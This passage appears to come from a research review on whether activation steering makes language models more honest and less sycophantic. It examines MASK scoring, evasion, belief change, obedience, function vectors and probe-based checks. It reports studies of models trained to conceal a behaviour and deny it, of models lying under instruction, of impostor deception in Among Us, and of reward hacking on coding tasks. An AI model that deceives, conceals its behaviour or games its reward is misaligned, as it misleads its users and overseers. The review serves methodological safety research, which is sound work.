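Three of these changes raise 1 − P(lie) to 80%, but only one makes the model tell the truth more often. Counting only honest answers avoids that problem, but the count can rise without the model lying less. In the last row, honest answers rise from 25 to 40 while the model lies as often as before. A similar shift could explain Góral and colleagues' gain of 17.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, since Ren and colleagues found that the unsteered model was evasive or had no belief in 57.7% of cases.

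Researchers can rule out evasion by reporting all the categories before and after steering. Ren and colleagues did so for 30 unsteered models, but they report only 1 − P(lie) for their interventions. Herbster and colleagues also report a single MASK score per method, though their other honesty test provides some reassurance. It uses new scenarios similar to those used to create their vector, and its judge counts omission as dishonest, giving non-committal avoidance at most 59 points out of 100. Steering raised Llama's average from 24 to between 62 and 77. Evasion alone couldn't have produced those averages, so the model must have disclosed its mistakes at least some of the time.

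### Did the belief change instead?

If steering also changes a model's answers to the neutral questions, MASK could stop counting a statement as a lie even though the model still says the same thing under pressure. Suppose a model correctly believes that a drug is unsafe but says under pressure that it is safe. If steering makes the model answer "safe" to the neutral questions too, MASK will score it as honest but inaccurate.

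Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that prompts, too, sometimes seem to change a model's beliefs, so an apparent lie is better described as an honest statement. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that claim new evidence, but a steering vector could still change the model's beliefs.

A researcher should ask the neutral questions with and without steering and report how many beliefs changed or became inconsistent. The single honesty scores in the two steering studies don't show this. This comparison matters most for the method that lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, because a model that has lost knowledge may have fewer consistent beliefs for its answers to contradict.

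In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their method, a permanent edit to the model's weights, with CAA on two sets of questions that come with orders to lie. They elicited beliefs only from the original model. If an intervention changed a belief, an honest answer would count as a lie, so their score is more likely to understate honesty than overstate it. They also dropped every question that the original model got wrong. This ensures that the model knew the answers, but it also makes honest and accurate answers the same on the remaining questions. Averaged over five models, CAA raised the share of honest answers from 63.0% to 78.7% on one set and from 54.5% to 74.8% on the other.

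They also checked for a habit of answering "true". When choosing settings, they rejected any that lowered honesty by 5 points or more on either the statements the model believed or those it disbelieved.

### Or did the model just stop obeying?

In most of these tests, the model lies because its prompt tells or encourages it to. A model that followed its instructions less closely would therefore lie less, even if it were no more disposed to be honest. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that the unsteered model is only playing a character and does not intend to deceive anyone.

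Herbster and colleagues found a result that fits the obedience explanation. In their own scenarios, moving activations to the target raised Llama's honesty from 24 to 77 when they steered every token, including the prompt, but only to 42 when they steered the reply alone. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. But steering the prompt also changes activations at many more tokens, so the larger effect could be due to the bigger intervention.

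Harmless instructions would help show whether steering made a model more honest or less obedient. A researcher could tell the model, in the same part of the prompt as the order to lie, to speak like a medieval innkeeper or to answer only in questions. If the steered model ignores these instructions as readily as the order to lie, steering has weakened obedience. The researcher could also ask for three wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz. This deceives nobody, so an honest model should comply, but a model that steering had only made averse to false sentences might refuse.

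Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues analysed whether their edited models still complied with legitimate requests. For a separate edit against sexist content, they chose settings that limited how much worse a model could become at following harmless instructions about style. They present the method as a way to reduce compliance with particular instructions, which is a narrower claim than that it makes a model honest.

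Two of Herbster and colleagues' general benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, provide a partial test because they consist of ordinary requests. With either selective method, Qwen scored close to the unsteered model on both benchmarks, so the methods hadn't made it disobedient in general. They could still have made it less responsive to an assigned role.

A better argument against the obedience explanation comes from models whose prompts didn't tell them to lie. Herbster and colleagues used their vector on versions of Llama that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator discovered the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases with steering, compared with 42% to 44% without. Since the concealment came from training, weaker attention to the prompt doesn't easily explain the increase, which is evidence of greater candour, at least about the model's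 own behaviour.

Their experiment with the game Among Us, in which "impostors" must deceive the other players to win, is harder to interpret. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduced ability. But the target method had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the extra wins may have come from the impostors playing worse. The impostors would also lose more often if steering made them less inclined to play their assigned role.

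### The same vector in six stories

If steering changes a general disposition to lie, the effect should appear in more than one kind of situation. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, tested a vector for cheating on programming tasks, built from a Qwen model's reasoning when it decided to cheat and when it declined to. They then had the steered model write short stories in which the main character is asked a question and answering honestly would have bad consequences. The table shows how often the character lied, out of 20 stories per cell.

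| Story | Steered away from cheating | Unsteered | Steered toward cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job candidate's exaggerated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| A stereo that broke after its warranty ended | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| A father who missed his daughter's scene in a play | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| A loaf of rye bread that the parents took back | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| A scraped car | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| A cheap sweater given as a present | 5% | 20% | 20% |

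Averaged over the stories, steering away from cheating reduced lies from 33% to 27%. Evasions, which Meek and colleagues labelled separately, fell from about 3% to zero, so the characters weren't just dodging the question more often. But the effect varied widely. Across nine steering strengths, the rank correlation between strength and lying was 0.92 for the rye bread and 0.07 for the résumé. Lies about the résumé rose from 14 stories to 18, which could easily be chance but gives no sign that the vector made that character more honest.

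The stories also may not measure the model's own honesty. A novelist who writes about a liar isn't lying, and the model isn't trying to convince anyone that the stereo broke in the post. Ren and colleagues left obviously fictional settings out of MASK for this reason. The experiment shows that a vector from programming can change how often a model writes about lying, but this could happen without changing how often it lies to its users.

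## Does changed behaviour show a changed internal state?

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence about what happens inside the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, if changing activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation influences the behaviour. But researchers can draw three different conclusions from a steering experiment, each stronger than the last:

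- Steering changed the answer.
- The effect depends on the direction of the vector, and not only on the size of the disturbance.
- Steering changed a state that the model's later computation uses.

A behavioural score can show that the answer changed, and control directions can show that the effect depends on the direction used. Neither can show that later layers use the altered activations as, for example, a record of how much the user's opinion should count. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity requires that kind of evidence. Shih, Winnicki and Darve looked for it in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a task where a changed state has only one correct consequence.

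### Editing a state and changing the next move

In the task, a model starts from a known state, reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. There are eight states. In one version they behave like the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, which multiply as follows:

ij = k, jk = i, ki = j, and reversing the order of any of these products changes its sign.

Each move multiplies the current state from the left. Starting from 1, the move j followed by i gives ij = +k, while i followed by j gives ji = −k. The letter depends only on which moves have come so far, but the sign also depends on their order, so the model has to account for the order.

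Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this task. They then added a difference between average activations at the token that gave the current sign, so that the model's activations there resembled those for the opposite sign. This is similar to CAA, except that they changed the activations only within a 16-dimensional subspace. The written text stayed the same, so where it contained +k, the edited activations corresponded to −k.

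If the model computes from the edited state, it should apply the next move to −k. It did so in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in a version based on the symmetries of a square. Control edits in 16 other dimensions produced this result only about 2% of the time.

This alone doesn't prove that the edit changed a state, because it might have planted an answer, such as "plus". To find out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move:

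| | Next move is i | Next move is j |
|---|---|---|
| Original state, +k | −j | +i |
| Edited state, −k | +j | −i |
| Planted answer, "plus" | plus | plus |

A planted "plus" would appear after any move, but a model that computes from −k should answer "plus" after i and "minus" after j. In the quaternion version, the model gave the sign that fitted the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the sign that fitted the alternative. In the other version, the difference was 68 points.

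In both versions, though, reversing the sign of a state always reverses the sign of the next state, so an edit that only made the model reverse its next answer would also pass the test. Another control makes this explanation unlikely. Shih and colleagues inserted activations from a different sequence that had actually reached the edited state, but whose next sign was wrong for the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases instead of copying the other sequence. There is no obvious reason why activations from an ordinary run would contain an instruction to reverse an answer.

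They also traced how later layers used the edit. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection from the edited sign to the point where the model computes the next sign removed 94% of the effect. In the other version, the effect was spread more widely, and blocking four connections removed 69%.

The main result held in a Mistral model, at 93% and 94%. When the Qwen model had to write the preceding steps itself, the edit redirected the next state in 90% of cases in the square version but only 66% in the quaternion version, below the 70% threshold Shih and colleagues had set in advance. This is still strong evidence that editing activations can change a state the model computes from, at least after the model has been trained to write that state down.

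### Function vectors are much larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a kind of steering vector meant to make a model perform a task. To build one, a researcher finds the attention heads that contribute most to the task and averages their outputs over many prompts.

In the quaternion task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that Shih and colleagues identified as holding the state. Two interventions with fairly similar success can therefore make very different changes at the same layer. The model might still have converted the function vector into the same state later, or used another state that nobody had found.

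Next they tried ordinary language tasks, in which the model sees ten examples and must continue the pattern. A correct translation prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt pairs the same Spanish words with the wrong English ones, so the examples no longer demonstrate translation. Adding the function vector to a shuffled prompt should make the model translate anyway.

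If the function vector works by restoring the activation that a correct prompt produces, then inserting that activation at that layer should also work. The function vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table gives the effects as percentages of the gain from inserting the correct activations at every remaining layer.

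| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

At its usual size, the function vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. It worked well at that size but hardly at all when scaled to match the natural difference.

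We can't conclude much about the direction from its failure at natural size, because the model's own activation didn't work either. Information about the task may be spread over several layers, or over the earlier tokens, which still came from the shuffled prompt. The results do show that the large vector didn't work by recreating the natural activation at that layer. But they come from one task and one layer in each model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there.

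In another experiment, Shih and colleagues tested whether the model quickly turned the function vector into a lasting internal state. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already done this, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. So the effect seems to need the vector to remain through most of the network. Part of the effect was also tied to particular answer labels, as Gao and colleagues found for CAA.

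### Do unusual activations mean an unusual route?

A vector 77 times the natural size will probably push activations well outside their usual range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often do this, including some that use average differences. This can be harmless, since later layers may ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate pathways the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Such a pathway might produce the answer the researcher expected, or change the model's behaviour only in situations she didn't test.

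In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used an optimizer to search for directions that would change a model's answer, for example from "he" to "she" after a sentence about a king. When the planted pathways moved individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful pronoun changes came mainly through those pathways. Optimization evidently tends to produce vectors that work through a shortcut when one is available.

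The results were much more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. For interventions that added an average difference, the closest equivalent of CAA, the figure was at most 0.2%. However, the check detected almost none of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen tested only pronouns and simple grammar, and multiplied average differences by at most 5.

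An activation's distance from the model's ordinary activations was a poor guide to whether an edit worked through the model's normal pathway. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to ordinary activations, by two common distance measures, than edits that succeeded in the normal way. The ratios of 77 and 26 are a good reason to investigate further, but they don't by themselves show that steering used a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

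### What carries over to honesty and sycophancy?

Nobody can calculate what a slightly less deferential model should say next, so an edit to a model's deference has no single correct result. There may also be no state to edit, because the model's deference could lie in how its weights respond to every conversation. In that case, no token would hold a value for deference that a researcher could rewrite.

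To test whether steering changed the disposition, a researcher can keep the steering vector fixed, change what the user does, and check whether the answer changes as expected from the new disposition. A less deferential model should still accept a true claim, which is what dual-stance tests check. It should also change its mind when a user gives good evidence but not when he merely repeats himself, which a model steered only to say "no" can't do.

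Passing this test would be weaker evidence than the quaternion result, because several internal changes could produce the same pattern. The model might defer less, or it might have become better at recalling facts or judging evidence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. Steering models toward treating a question as "unknown" turned uncertain errors into refusals to answer far more readily than it did confident errors. This could happen because steering changed the models' sense of what they know, or because a uniform push toward "I don't know" affects uncertain answers first, since they need the smallest push.

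The comparison of sizes needs no update rule, so it applies here too. A researcher could measure how far the activations move when a prompt asks the model to be frank instead of flattering, and compare that distance with the length of the steering vector. She could also subtract the vector at a later layer. If sycophancy stayed low, she would know that the layers in between had converted the vector into something more lasting, but she wouldn't know what it was.

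### Checking the manipulation as well as the outcome

Psychologists have a similar problem when they try to change a state of mind. To study how anger affects generosity, they have to make people angry, and a drop in donations doesn't prove that they succeeded, because the procedure may have made people tired instead. Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, writes that a manipulation should change the construct of interest "and only that construct". Many experiments therefore include a manipulation check, a separate measure of whether the manipulation worked, such as a rating of how angry people feel.

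*Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2021) examined 348 manipulations from a leading journal. Researchers had created the vast majority of them for a single study without validating them beforehand. For nearly half, the only evidence of validity was that they seemed plausible. Chester and Lasko recommend testing manipulations before using them and estimating their effects on several related constructs. The same advice applies to steering vectors, which researchers also tend to build for a single study. Validating a sycophancy benchmark shows that the outcome measure is sound, but not that the vector changes sycophancy.

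A manipulation check can measure the wrong thing. In some experiments, people recall an occasion when they had little control and then rate how much control they had. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that a low rating may show only that they remembered a suitable occasion, not that they feel powerless now. Asking a steered model whether it is cautious is a similarly weak check, because steering vectors can change a model's self-reports without changing its choices.

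*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* raises another concern about noticeable measures placed between the treatment and the outcome. For example, a question about anger may remind people that they are angry, or make them guess the study's purpose. Researchers can avoid this more easily with a model, by asking the question in a separate run or reading the activations without asking anything.

### Fat-handed interventions

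Even an accurate check that a manipulation changed the intended construct doesn't show what else it changed. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it affects the outcome along more than one causal path. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, where a soft intervention influences a variable without fixing its value. Steering is soft because it adds to the existing activations, and it is probably fat-handed in most cases because it changes many features of the activations at once.

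It is risky to infer a causal link from two changes that occur together. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding coincides with a drop in pressure in certain cells. This correlation doesn't prove that the folding consists in what happens in the cells, since the touch might have caused each change separately.

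Steering could change an internal reading and a model's behaviour together even if neither affects the other. Suppose that, for each unit of steering strength, one part of the vector lowers an internal reading of deference by 1 and another part makes the model 10 percentage points less likely to agree. As the strength increases, the reading and the rate of agreement will be perfectly correlated.

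Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest trying many different interventions. If every known way of making the leaves fold also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the changes in the cells are part of the folding. For sycophancy, a researcher could use prompts, fine-tuning and several dissimilar steering vectors. If every intervention that reduced sycophancy also lowered the reading, she would have better reason to think that the reading reflects the disposition. One clear exception would show that sycophancy can fall without the reading falling.

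### Why a probe along the steering vector is a weak check

The reading in such an experiment would normally come from a probe, a formula that estimates some quantity from a model's activations. A linear probe has the form

reading = w·h + b,

where h is the activation vector and w and b are numbers fitted to examples. If steering adds αv to h, the reading at that layer changes by

α w·v.

If the probe's direction w equals the steering vector v, steering changes the probe's reading by α‖v‖² on every prompt. Adding the vector guarantees this change, so it doesn't show that the model's disposition changed.

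Using a different probe or layer doesn't necessarily help. A probe fitted to the same examples as the steering vector will often overlap with it, so w·v won't be zero. The residual stream also carries the added vector forward, so a probe at a later layer will detect it too.

Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, found a related problem in simulated psychology experiments. When a manipulation worked well and the check was accurate, the check's results nearly duplicated the group assignments. This made estimates of how much of the effect passed through the psychological attribute unstable. A probe along the steering vector is an extreme case because the change it records is just the steering strength in different units.

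A better check separates the added vector from the model's response to it. Let Δ be the change in everything that the layers after the intervention add to the residual stream. At a later layer, the reading changes by

α w·v + w·Δ.

The researcher knows α, w and v, so she can subtract the first term, α(w·v). The remainder, w·Δ, comes from the model's own computation. She could instead use a probe perpendicular to v, which makes the first term zero. Either way, she should repeat the measurement with control directions, since a general disturbance could also change w·Δ.

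Even this would show only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. In the state-tracking experiments, a probe could read the current sign with 100% accuracy in every model, because the token itself was the sign. But editing the sign redirected the next state only in models that had learned to write down every step. In the original models, and in models fine-tuned only to give the final state, the edits' success rate stayed near chance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which covers three concepts in three models, the direction that best detected a concept was never the one that steered it best.

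To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher can reverse the change. She first finds a component of the activations that tracks deference in unsteered conversations, for example by varying how hard the user pushes. Then she steers the model as usual but resets that component to its unsteered value at a later layer. If the model goes back to agreeing with false claims, and resetting other components of the same size doesn't have this effect, she has good evidence that steering worked through something related to deference. Shih and colleagues used much the same logic when they tested the effect of blocking an attention connection.

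### When does the internal route matter?

Many users of steering don't need to know whether it changed the model's internal state. Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to stop praising bad code. It can test the steered assistant on thousands of good and bad programs like those its customers write. If the reviews are accurate and nothing else gets worse, the company has what it wanted, whether steering changed a disposition or took an unnatural route through the network. Liu and Chen consider an unnatural route a problem for claims about how a model normally works, but perhaps not for the claim that a vector is enough to control its behaviour.

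How steering changed the behaviour matters much more when predicting what the model will do in an untested situation. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses total cholesterol as an example. The total includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two treatments could lower the total by the same amount, one by reducing LDL and the other by reducing HDL. Someone who knew only the total would expect the same benefit from both, but the second might do harm.

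Two steering vectors might each reduce agreement with false claims from 60% to 20%. One makes the model give less weight to the user's opinion, and the other makes it less responsive to anything the user writes. The two steered models look identical on short questions about false claims. But if a user corrects a real mistake with a page of good evidence, the first model should accept the correction, while the second might ignore it.

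A researcher who thinks of a particular case can test it, which is usually easier than tracing the steering vector's effect through the network. Evidence from tracing is most useful for cases she can't list in advance or can't safely try, such as a conversation that runs for weeks or advice in an emergency. Without it, she has to assume that the untested situations resemble the tested ones in whatever ways affect what the vector does.
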